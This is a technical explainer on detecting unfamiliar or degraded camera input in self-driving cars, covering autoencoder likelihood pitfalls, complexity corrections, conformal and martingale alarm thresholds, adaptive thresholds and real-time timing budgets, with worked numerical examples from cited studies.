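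VAEs and a third type of model also gave house numbers (SVHN) higher likelihoods. The gap persisted throughout Glow's training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it. A Glow model trained on SVHN, however, did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, and the group concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Moving pixel values closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets.

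A broader explanation, proposed by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), is that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, ending with a single colour, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. They then measured complexity by how far a lossless image format such as PNG could compress each picture. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. By their account, compressed size alone would detect unfamiliar images with about the same accuracy as the neural network. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same dependence in newer image generators.

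A rival explanation is that the most likely images are not the typical ones. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, so one that is too high also counts as suspicious. The test detected the unfamiliar dataset in several of the difficult pairings, but Serrà and colleagues object that it needs a batch of inputs of the same kind. A car could use consecutive frames, but these are nearly identical and add little evidence.

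The two accounts are compatible, and both apply to reconstruction error, which is one part of a VAE's likelihood. Xiao, Yan and Amit found in *Likelihood Regret* (2020) that VAEs reconstruct unfamiliar images surprisingly well. The complexity account also fits the previous section's test, in which Yong and Brintrup's VAE reconstructed images of house numbers better than the photographs it had trained on.

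### Dark frames, fog and a speed-limit sign

The images that are easiest to reconstruct may be the least informative for the driving software. If a failing camera cuts every pixel value to a fifth and the reconstruction darkens in proportion, the differences between the two also shrink to a fifth, so the squared error falls to a twenty-fifth. Fog has a similar effect because it blends the view with a nearly uniform grey. If it halves the contrast and the reconstruction fades equally, the squared error falls to a quarter. Feng and colleagues measured image entropy, which is high when neighbouring pixels vary a lot, and found that artificial fog lowered it considerably while artificial rain hardly changed it.

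In practice, the error can also rise, as Hussain and colleagues found in fog after training only on sunny drives. A decoder that has never produced a grey or dark scene may reconstruct one badly, which raises the error, while the scene's lack of detail lowers it. Which effect is larger depends on the network and the training data, so a developer can't assume that more fog means a higher score.

A harmless novelty can raise the score. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their VAE in a simulated emergency-braking task, in light rain like that in the training images. About five seconds into one normal run, the car approached a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly, and the evidence for an anomaly grew until the car had passed the sign. If a dimming camera can lower the score while a road sign raises it, no threshold on pixel error alone will classify both correctly.

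Following the typicality idea, a developer could add a second threshold for unusually low errors. It would catch black or fogged frames that are too easy to reconstruct. It would also raise false alarms in plain scenes, such as a tunnel or the back of a white van filling the view at a red light.

### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood by subtracting the image's complexity:

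$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x)-C(x).$$

$C(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per value, and a higher $S$ means a more anomalous image. If a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits under the trained model and 5.0 under the compressor, its score is 3.5 − 5.0 = −1.5. A house number that takes 2.4 and 3.2 bits scores −0.8, so it is correctly ranked as more anomalous. With Glow, this correction raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs showing other categories, the AUROC was only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with another model.

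In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed another remedy, which compares two models. The second model trains on randomly altered inputs so that it learns mainly background patterns, and the score depends on how much better the first model predicts the image. This should cancel out the effect of an easily predicted background.

Both methods worked well on the models they were designed for. Xiao and colleagues tested both on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, alongside Mahalanobis distance in the latent code and their own score, likelihood regret. The table gives the AUROC for each type of unfamiliar image.

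| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Likelihood ratio | Latent distance | Likelihood regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 0.875 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.431 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.994 |

The complexity correction detects the house numbers but ranks nearly all the random noise as more normal than the photographs. Noise barely compresses, so the correction subtracts a large amount from its anomaly score, and a VAE's likelihood for noise isn't low enough to make up for it. In a car, the correction would help detect fog but miss electronic noise from a damaged camera. The likelihood ratio and the latent distance do little for the original problem. Xiao and colleagues attribute the ratio's failure to the VAE's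 bottleneck, which smooths the background and so weakens the contrast between the two models.

Likelihood regret scores an image by how much the VAE's estimate of its log-likelihood rises when the code distribution is optimized for that image alone. The encoder produces the initial distribution, and an optimizer then adjusts either that distribution or the encoder itself while the decoder stays fixed. The gain is small for images like the training data because the initial distribution is already close to the best. If the optimizer can also adjust the decoder, it can fit almost any image, and the AUROC for house numbers drops to 0.195.

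Likelihood regret is the only score in the table with no complete failure, but it detects faces poorly and does no better (0.691) on photographs of places and scenes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to textures that both sets share with CIFAR-10. Road scenes that combine familiar parts in an unusual way, such as the overturned truck, are probably also hard for it to detect. The score also takes up to 0.3 seconds per image to compute, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres.

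Feng and colleagues adapted the complexity correction to driving. They leave the pixel error unchanged for most frames and increase it only if the frame's entropy $H(x)$ is below the training average $H_{\text{train}}$:

$$s(x)=\max\!\left(1,\frac{H_{\text{train}}}{H(x)}\right)\times\text{mean squared error}.$$

This follows their description, but their printed formula has a minimum instead of the maximum. The correction doesn't reduce the error of complex frames, so it shouldn't make noise look normal, but its effect is mild. With their average entropy of 5.364 for real-world training footage, it multiplies the error of a foggy frame with an entropy of 4 by 1.34, which would not make up for the error falling to a quarter. In their tests, it improved detection of darkness in simulated footage and of fog in real footage, but not of fog in simulated footage.

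### Choosing parts of the code with a beta-VAE

A beta-VAE is a VAE whose Kullback–Leibler term has a weight β other than the standard 1. Values above 1 tend to make the numbers in the code represent separate properties, so one might track brightness and another rain. A monitor could then use only the numbers that matter for safety and ignore those for properties such as building style.

Changing β does not fix the likelihood problem. When Xiao and colleagues varied β from 0.1 to 10, the likelihood's AUROC for house numbers stayed between 0.153 and 0.194. Any benefit has to come from choosing the right parts of the latent code.

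In 2020, Shreyas Ramakrishna and colleagues proposed a way to choose which numbers in the code to use. For each number, a program calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence on pairs of neighbouring frames from normal drives. It keeps the numbers whose divergence changes most between frames, assuming that they carry the most information about the scene. Developers then find which of these numbers responds most strongly to a particular condition, such as rain. This requires examples of the condition, so the method loses part of the advantage of training on normal data alone.

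The choice of numbers may also change when the network is retrained. Feng and colleagues rebuilt this detector with a 30-number code, β at 1.4 and nine selected numbers. When they trained the same network on different footage, a number that had been among the most informative could drop out of the selection. They also took this detector and one based on pixel error, trained them on simulated drives and tested them on real ones, and then did the reverse. In six of the eight tests the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower. Their own VAE, which takes motion between frames as its input, lost little accuracy when simulated and real drives were swapped in the same way. This suggests that the other two detectors had learned the appearance of a particular dataset along with the content of its scenes.

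### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Recent methods change what the decoder has to rebuild. They pass the image through a vision network that other researchers have already trained on a large, general collection of pictures. At each position, the network produces a list of numbers, called features, that describe textures, shapes and parts of objects. The developers leave this network unchanged and train a decoder to reproduce its features on normal images only. Genilotti and colleagues describe two such methods, RD4AD and Dinomaly, which compare original and rebuilt features at several levels of detail. A common measure of the difference is

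$$e(u,v)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\cos\big(E_\ell(u,v),D_\ell(u,v)\big)\right),$$

where $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are the original and rebuilt features at level $\ell$. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional, so perfect agreement gives an error of 0. The result is again an error map, though a coarser one, because each position covers a patch of the image.

Comparing features instead of pixels solves part of the simplicity problem. A grey box on grey asphalt may differ from the road by only a few brightness levels and still have very different features. The cosine also ignores the overall size of the feature vectors, so a weaker signal doesn't automatically lower the error, whereas it does with squared pixel differences. However, a network that has learned to recognise objects under any lighting may produce almost the same features when a camera's colours drift, so a feature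 score could miss a sensor fault that pixel error would catch.

The decoder can also learn to reconstruct features it has never seen. Genilotti and colleagues reject pixel autoencoders because they reconstruct anomalies too well, but reconstructing features doesn't guarantee success. In their simulated road scenes, Dinomaly located anomalies far more precisely than RD4AD did. They compared only feature-based methods, so their results don't show how much either one improves on a pixel autoencoder.

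Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks can learn different features from the same training data. A monitor that uses either pixel or feature scores may therefore give a low anomaly score to an image that the driving software misreads. Developers could reduce this mismatch by having the decoder rebuild features from the driving software's own network, but they would have to retrain the decoder whenever that network changed. Both the driving software and the monitor would also miss any object that left no trace in those features.

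## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding over time

The alarm threshold, like the training data, comes mostly from normal driving. Designers usually choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, then set the threshold at the score that normal frames exceed at that rate. Even a low rate per frame can produce many false alarms when a camera delivers ten or more frames a second, so most monitors also combine the scores of several frames before raising an alarm.

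### A threshold from a fitted curve

Stocco and Calzana set SelfOracle's threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. This is a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, with a longer tail on the right. Its density at an error $x$ is

$$f(x)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x},$$

where $\alpha$ is the shape, $\beta$ is the rate, and $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is $\alpha/\beta$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha}/\beta$.

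Stocco and Calzana justify the gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error is normally distributed around zero, with a variance that depends on the pixel. The sum of the squares of such errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. If the errors were independent and had equal variance, it would follow one exactly, with $\alpha$ equal to half the number of pixel values. An image with 10,000 values would then have an $\alpha$ of 5,000, and normal frames would all have nearly the same error. The published fit for one VAE has an $\alpha$ of 15, as if each image held only 30 independent values. The errors are not independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together and some scenes are harder to reconstruct than others. The gamma curve is therefore best seen as a convenient shape that happens to match the histogram of errors.

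The fitting program looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed errors most probable. For any given $\alpha$, the best curve has a mean equal to the average error, and the program then finds $\alpha$ by numerical search. The published values are $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=392$, which give a mean error of about 0.038 and a standard deviation of about 0.010. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution and $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm rate that the developer accepts, the threshold is

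$$\theta=F^{-1}(1-\epsilon).$$

| False-alarm target | Threshold |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

The paper uses $\beta$ in two ways. In the density formula it is a rate, but in the fitting formula, $\beta=\bar e/\alpha$ with $\bar e$ as the average error, it is a scale, which is one divided by the rate. The rate here is 392, so the scale is about 0.0026. Entering 392 as the scale would give a mean error of 5,880, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

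In the driving conditions of the training data, the VAE's false-alarm rate was 4.6 percent with a 5 percent target and 0.2 percent with a 1 percent target. Stocco and Calzana take this as support for the gamma curve. The match is good at 5 percent, but at 1 percent the threshold was stricter than intended. Lowering the target from 5 to 1 percent cut the share of upcoming failures that the VAE caught from 77 to 56 percent.

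They also fitted the curve to errors on the training images instead of a separate calibration set, which tends to set the threshold too low.

### Averaging out single bad frames

A glint of sunlight can spoil one frame without affecting the driving. SelfOracle therefore compares the threshold with an average of recent errors:

$$\bar e_t=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{t-i}.$$

Suppose the monitor averages the error over the last $k = 10$ frames, normal frames have an error of 0.038, and the threshold is 0.056. A glint raises one frame's error to 0.15, which would trigger an alarm if the monitor checked each frame separately. The average reaches only 0.049 and returns to normal once the bad frame leaves the window. A single bad frame would need an error above 0.218 to set off the alarm.

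Averaging delays the alarm. If fog suddenly raises every error to 0.08, each foggy frame adds 0.0042 to the average, and the score passes 0.056 after five frames. At ten frames per second that takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Passing the 1 percent threshold of 0.065 would take seven frames. Larger errors trigger the alarm sooner, and two frames at 0.15 are enough to pass the lower threshold. A permanent rise to 0.055 never triggers an alarm because the average stays below both thresholds.

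Averaging also lowers the false-alarm rate, because averages vary less than single errors and a threshold fitted to single errors is too high for them. This may be one reason why SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was so low at the 1 percent target. Averaging the calibration errors in the same way before fitting the curve corrects the mismatch.

### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

Stocco and Calzana divided their test drives into windows of about three seconds. An hour contains 1,200 such windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about 12 false alarms an hour. In familiar conditions, the VAE had a rate of 0.2 percent, which is still more than two an hour. When the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog, the rate at the same threshold rose to 5.2 percent, about 62 an hour, in windows where the car was not about to crash or leave the road. Stocco and Calzana did not count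 repeated false alarms in neighbouring windows.

False alarms tend to come in clusters. A rate of twelve an hour might mean that the detector wrongly flagged twelve windows of sensor data in one long tunnel and none elsewhere. A passenger would find that less annoying than a brake tap every five minutes.

A false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per frame or per window. If 1 percent of frames exceed the threshold and the 30 frames in a window are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 26 percent. If the frames are identical, the chance is 1 percent. Real video falls between these cases, so developers have to measure the rate on whole windows. The time between false alarms also depends on how often readings arrive. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a threshold that corresponds to one false alarm in about three hours with a reading every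 ten seconds, or roughly one per thousand readings. At ten camera frames a second, the same rate per reading would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the fallback. A slight reduction in speed every few hours might be tolerable, but an emergency stop would have to be far rarer. If developers accepted one unnecessary stop in 100 hours, the rate per three-second window could be no more than one in 120,000. They could calculate a threshold for that target from a gamma curve, but SelfOracle's training images covered only about three hours of driving, so the threshold would fall in a part of the curve where there are hardly any data.

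### Comparing a frame with a calibration set

Cai and Koutsoukos used a method that needs no fitted curve, called inductive conformal anomaly detection. The developer scores every image in the calibration set once and stores the results. On the road, the monitor calculates a p-value for each new score $s$, which is the share of the $n$ calibration scores $s_i$ that are at least as high:

$$p=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n}.$$

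The braking test had 2,040 calibration images. If 51 of them had errors at least as large as the new frame's, the frame's p-value would be 51/2,040, or 0.025. The simplest version of the method raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below the accepted false-alarm rate $\epsilon$.

The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If 99 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the new score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the new score is the highest therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, whatever the distribution of the scores. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) adds one to both the count and $n$ to include the new frame. This keeps the p-value above zero, because a zero would cause problems in the calculations below.

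The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure detection, so even a score drawn at random would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With 99 independent calibration scores and a 1 percent target, there is about a 5 percent chance that a particular set gives a true false-alarm rate above 3 percent. With 1,999 scores, the true rate would usually lie within about 0.4 percentage points of the target. Since the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration scores is $1/(n+1)$, a target of one false alarm in 120,000 windows requires about 120,000 calibration windows.

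### Adding up evidence over time

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes between testing whether a single observation looks unusual and testing whether a whole stream still behaves as it did before. A p-value for one frame covers only the first, but a driver may care about the second. A mattress on the road may be visible for two seconds, while a dirty lens affects every frame until someone cleans it, so evidence about the lens can build up from many slightly unusual frames.

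A martingale is a running total of such evidence. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it through a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. Cai and Koutsoukos use bets that pay off when p-values are small. Each p-value multiplies the gambler's wealth by $a\,p^{a-1}$, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $a=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.8 cuts it to 0.56 of its former value. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row turn one unit into almost ten million. To avoid choosing $a$, Cai and Koutsoukos average over all its values:

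$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{N}a\,p_i^{\,a-1}\,da.$$

If the frames are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $c$ is then at most $1/c$. An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 100 would therefore have at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however long the drive. That is a much stronger guarantee than a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window, which would produce a false alarm within minutes.

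But a gambler who bets on anomalies loses nearly all their wealth during a long normal drive. With $a=0.5$, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.19 per normal frame on average. After 1,000 normal frames, getting back to one unit would take about 120 consecutive frames with a p-value of 0.01, or 12 seconds at ten frames per second. A monitor therefore has to discount old evidence. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes a method that starts a new martingale at every observation and combines them by a weighted sum or maximum. The developer can set the alarm level to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, or to achieve a chosen average number of observations before one. For one false alarm in ten hours at ten frames per second, that average must be 360,000 frames.

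Cai and Koutsoukos discard old evidence in a simpler way, by computing the martingale from only a few p-values at a time. For each frame, their VAE draws $N$ latent codes, and the reconstruction errors give $N$ p-values, which they combine into one martingale value, $M_t$. Deep SVDD, which measures distance from a centre instead of reconstructing the image, gives only one score per frame, so they use the p-values of the last $N$ frames instead. They then raise an alarm when the martingale passes a threshold.

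The VAE version has one more step, a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which carries evidence over from frame to frame:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log M_t-\delta).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and then resets the sum to zero. Subtracting the constant $\delta$ at every frame keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. One of their settings was $N=10$, $\delta=6$ and $\tau=156$. If $\log M_t$ is 40 for a single frame, the sum rises to 34, and normal frames with values near zero return it to zero within six frames. If $\log M_t$ stays at 20, the sum grows by 14 per frame and passes the threshold after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds at their 20 frames per second. If it stays at 8, the alarm takes almost four seconds, and if it stays at 5, the sum never grows and there is no alarm. Like the moving average, the sum reduces false alarms but slows detection. However, it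 can respond to a weak anomaly that persists, as long as $\log M_t$ stays above $\delta$.

### The braking and painted-road tests

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car started about 100 metres from a stopped vehicle, travelling towards it at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller had to stop the car one to three metres short of the vehicle. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100 that changes only how the scene looks, not how well the tyres grip. The 8,160 training images and the calibration images had rain settings between 0 and 20.

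The test used 200 braking episodes. The rain level stayed below 20 in 108 of these and rose gradually past 20 in the other 92. In one plotted episode from the rainy group, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle. Each version of the detector caught all 92 rainy episodes and raised between 0 and 2 false alarms in the 108 normal ones, depending on the settings.

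Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, added a test on real driving footage recorded by Ford. They trained on a cloudy drive along freeways and bridges, and used sunny residential streets as the anomaly.

| Test | False alarms | Missed anomalies | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated rain, VAE | 0–2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.9–1.0 s |
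| Simulated rain, deep SVDD | 0–2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.6–1.0 s |
| Ford footage, VAE | 0 of 50 | 0–1 of 50 | 1.5–1.9 s |
| Ford footage, deep SVDD | 0 of 50 | 0–1 of 50 | 1.4–1.9 s |

These results are good, but the tests were short. The normal braking episode that Cai and Koutsoukos plotted lasted seven seconds, and if that was typical, the 108 normal episodes add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Zero false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. They also chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings with a short average delay, and they don't mention using a separate set of episodes for this search. In 2022, when they tuned the settings for no false alarms, the detectors missed 0 to 2 of the 92 rainy episodes.

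The rain increased gradually, which makes the one-second delay less worrying. The delay was measured from when the rain setting passed 20, and the setting rose by at most half a point per frame, so after 18 frames it had risen by no more than 9 points. Just above 20, the distance estimates were still nearly as accurate as before. The 2022 version also weighted the reconstruction errors by how much each pixel influenced the distance estimate. This made the VAE less sensitive to the speed-limit sign that had disturbed it in one normal run, but lengthened the average delay to between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds.

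The cumulative sum helped a great deal because about 32 percent of the VAE's martingale values for normal and rainy frames overlapped in the 2022 analysis. A threshold on single values would have caused many false alarms.

The other simulated test was an attack in which black lines painted on the road at a right turn misled a network that steered directly from camera images. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 attacked drives. The car crashed in 69 of them, and the detector raised an alarm in all 105. The 36 alarms without a crash were correct as anomaly detections, because the paint was unfamiliar, but they would count as false alarms if the detector were used to warn of crashes. Cai and Koutsoukos do not establish whether the images alone could distinguish the drives that crashed from those that didn't. The calibration set contained only 127 images. The reported results for this task cover only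 attacked drives, so they give no false-alarm rate for normal driving.

They also measured computing time on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The network that estimated the distance needed about 4 milliseconds per frame and deep SVDD about 2. The VAE needed 19 milliseconds with 5 codes, 37 with 10 and 75 with 20 (still 65 in the 2022 measurements). The braking simulation produced a frame every 50 milliseconds, so the version with 20 codes would have fallen behind, although they concluded that all versions could run in real time.

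### Why video breaks the guarantee

The martingale assumes that frames are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Video frames violate this assumption because a frame from a motorway almost always follows another from the same motorway. If a wall of ivy is hard to reconstruct, the errors stay high for several seconds, and each frame raises the martingale as if it were new evidence. The false-alarm rate may still be right on average over a year of driving, but the alarms come in bursts. The factors multiplied to form the martingale also no longer have an expected value of one given the earlier frames.

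Drawing several codes from one frame does not help. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos stated that the resulting p-values were independent and uniformly distributed. They corrected this in 2022, because the samples all depend on the same input and don't come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose a normal frame is harder to reconstruct than 99 percent of the calibration images, as about one in 100 is. Its ten samples will all have p-values near 0.01, and with $a=0.5$ the gambler's wealth reaches almost ten million. Under Ville's inequality, that should happen at most about once in ten million attempts. The thresholds in the braking test therefore came from trial runs. The theory provided the form of the score but no usable false-alarm rate.

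For the sliding window, the 2022 paper measured how quickly the correlation between scores fell as frames got further apart. In the braking test, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, and the example used a window of ten frames. The frames inside the window are still not independent, because neighbouring frames are closely related, as Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge.

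They also shuffled the images before splitting them into training and calibration sets. Shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable, but it also fills the calibration set with near-copies of training images, whose errors are likely to be lower than those on a new drive. On the road, the monitor would compute too many low p-values and raise too many alarms.

Kaur and colleagues treat each drive as an independent unit, so they pick one random 16-frame window from each calibration drive. Their score also takes time into account by using a network trained to recognise whether a window has been reversed, shuffled or sped up. The network tends to make more mistakes on unfamiliar sequences. This lets the method detect a frozen camera, which single-frame scores detected poorly in their tests.

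Independence is expensive, however. Their simulated weather test had only 13 calibration drives, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/14, or about 7 percent, and a single p-value could never have set off an alarm at a 5 percent target. They therefore compute 20 p-values for each window, using a different random alteration and selection of calibration windows each time, and combine them by Fisher's method:

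$$p_{\text{combined}}=t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!},\qquad t=p_1p_2\cdots p_n,$$

where $n$ is now the number of p-values. Two p-values of 0.1, for example, combine to 0.056. The formula assumes independent p-values. All 20 come from the same input window and the same 13 drives, so the objection to repeated VAE samples seems to apply here as well.

Kaur and colleagues also point out that a guarantee for a whole sequence would need a new calibration set for every input. No car can do that in real time, so they reuse a fixed set. If that set happens to contain only easy scenes, the same error affects every window of the drive. In a test on real footage, their average false-alarm rate still matched the target.

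Their comparison also shows that calibration can do little for a weak score. They trained the VAE detector from 2020 on clear daytime drives in CARLA and tested it on drives with fog, snow or darkness added by software. Its AUROC was 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for darkness, barely better than chance, while their own method scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The same kind of VAE had detected every rainy episode in the braking test, so a developer can't assume that success in one type of weather carries over to another.

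### Thresholds that follow the conditions

Even if frames were independent, a drive from a city into the countryside at dusk would violate exchangeability. A sensitive martingale should detect the change and raise an alarm, although nothing is wrong. Developers can avoid this false alarm by comparing new frames with the most relevant part of the calibration set. Suppose the set contains 1,800 daytime and 200 night images, and only 60 of them, all taken at night, have a higher error than a new night frame. The frame's ordinary p-value is 60/2,000, or 0.03. If the monitor gives weight only to the night images, the p-value is 60/200, or 0.3, and the frame looks normal.

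Prinster and colleagues build martingales from weighted p-values of this kind. One martingale tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system starts adjusting the weights. The main martingale stays low if the adjustment is enough. If the main martingale keeps growing, the new conditions are too different and the system raises an alarm. An alarm from the main martingale without any change in the inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. Their running example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, where doctors eventually learn the correct answer for each patient. A car has no such labels while driving. An autoencoder can use its input as the correct answer, but the two are then always identical, so an alarm can't indicate that the relation between them has changed.

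Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, let a program learn the weights from recent errors. Every ten observations, it adjusts them so that recent p-values are spread more evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing is wrong. For a given set of weights $w_i$ with sum $W$, the chance of a false alarm is at most

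$$\epsilon+\sum_{i}\frac{w_i}{W+1}\,d_i.$$

The number $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the score sequence would change if the new score and the $i$-th old one were swapped. For exchangeable scores it is zero, and the ordinary guarantee holds. Otherwise, putting more weight on old scores that resemble the new one lowers the bound. Nobody knows the $d_i$ on a real drive, so a developer can't compute the bound.

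The adaptive weights reduced the false-alarm rate from 11.1 percent with fixed calibration to 7.7 percent in tests of one forecasting model on seven benchmark collections. These rates are for each method's best threshold. Choosing it requires knowing the anomalies in advance, so a car would probably do worse. The collections contained signals such as web traffic and stock prices, but no driving data.

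### How an adaptive threshold can hide a fault

Martinez Gil and colleagues note that after an anomaly begins, their method "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution" and so produces fewer alarms. That suits a factory where an engineer needs only one message, but in a car, an alarm that stops while the anomaly continues could make it seem that the fault has cleared.

An adaptive threshold can adjust to a fault and miss it. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when the error exceeds 1.5 times its average over the last ten minutes. In normal driving the error is 0.038, so the threshold is 0.057. If mud suddenly raises the error to 0.098, the alarm starts at once, but the average also rises, and the alarm stops after about four and a half minutes even though the lens is just as dirty. If dirt builds up slowly and raises the error by 0.001 per minute, the alarm never starts. After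 an hour the error is 0.098, but the threshold is about 0.14. A fixed threshold of 0.056 would have raised the alarm after 18 minutes.

Some adaptive rules are designed to hold the alarm rate constant, including one that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. In a simple version with a 1 percent target, the threshold rises by 0.99 of a step after every frame that sets off an alarm and falls by 0.01 of a step after every frame that doesn't. These changes balance when 1 percent of frames set off an alarm, whether or not the camera is working properly. The rule therefore controls the total alarm rate, which equals the false-alarm rate only when nothing is wrong.

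A detector with a fixed threshold can still miss gradual faults if its score responds mainly to change. The method in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* fixes its threshold from calibration data, but its score emphasises sudden increases and is less sensitive to slow shifts. It would probably detect a stone hitting the lens but miss haze that builds up over a month.

Developers can limit the damage by combining an adaptive threshold with a fixed upper limit. They can also stop adaptation during an alarm and keep the alarm active until a separate check clears the sensor. Leaving alarm frames out of the recent average is not enough, because a slow fault never produces any. A more cautious design switches between a few fixed thresholds, such as one for day and one for night, each based on drives with sensors that engineers have inspected. The time of day and the car's position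 are safer guides to which threshold applies than image brightness, because a camera fault that darkens the image at noon would select the night threshold.

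## Meeting the time limits of a vehicle computer

A monitor runs in real time if it finishes every check before a deadline, usually the arrival of the next frame. If frames arrive every 50 milliseconds, a monitor that usually takes 30 milliseconds but sometimes takes 120 does not run in real time, even if its average is below 50.

Detection delay includes the time needed to collect data as well as the time the processor needs to check it. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026) describes an autoencoder that checks the messages between a car's control units for signs of an attack. It processes a block of 100 messages in 0.42 milliseconds. But at 2,000 messages per second, a realistic rate for a busy vehicle network, the block takes 50 milliseconds to fill, which accounts for nearly all of the delay.

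### From the camera to the brakes

Camera monitors also need to collect evidence over several frames before they raise an alarm. In the simulated braking test, Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE took about 18 frames, or 0.9 seconds. One of their cars started at 97 km/h (26.9 metres per second), and at that speed a car travels about 24 metres in 0.9 seconds. The table below includes the 0.9-second delay in a full time budget. The computing and evidence-collection times come from their tests, and the others are assumptions.

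| Step | Time | Distance at 97 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposing and transferring the image | 40 ms | 1.1 m |
| Waiting for a free processor | 20 ms | 0.5 m |
| Computing the score | 37 ms | 1.0 m |
| Collecting evidence from several frames | 900 ms | 24.2 m |
| Choosing a fallback and sending the command | 50 ms | 1.3 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 200 ms | 5.4 m |
| Total | 1,247 ms | 33.5 m |

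Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car then needs another 52 metres to stop.

Halving the computing time would directly save only half a metre of travel, but computing time also limits how many frames the monitor can check each second. If the monitor checked 10 frames a second instead of 20 and still needed 18 frames, collecting them would take 1.8 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 48 metres.

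A monitor that checks every frame falls further behind with each one if a check takes longer than the time between frames. The 20-code VAE needed 75 milliseconds per frame in a 50-millisecond cycle, so its result for a frame captured ten seconds into a drive would arrive five seconds late. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, saw such backlogs build up on small robot computers when they raised the frame rate.

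### What makes a check slow

Image resolution strongly affects processing time, because a convolutional network repeats its calculations across the whole image. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) timed a detector of unfamiliar road obstacles on a computer board for robots and vehicles, the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. The detector uses features from a pretrained vision network and has no autoencoder. Raising the image width from 640 to 896 pixels roughly doubled the number of pixels and increased the time per frame from 13.3 to 28.2 milliseconds.

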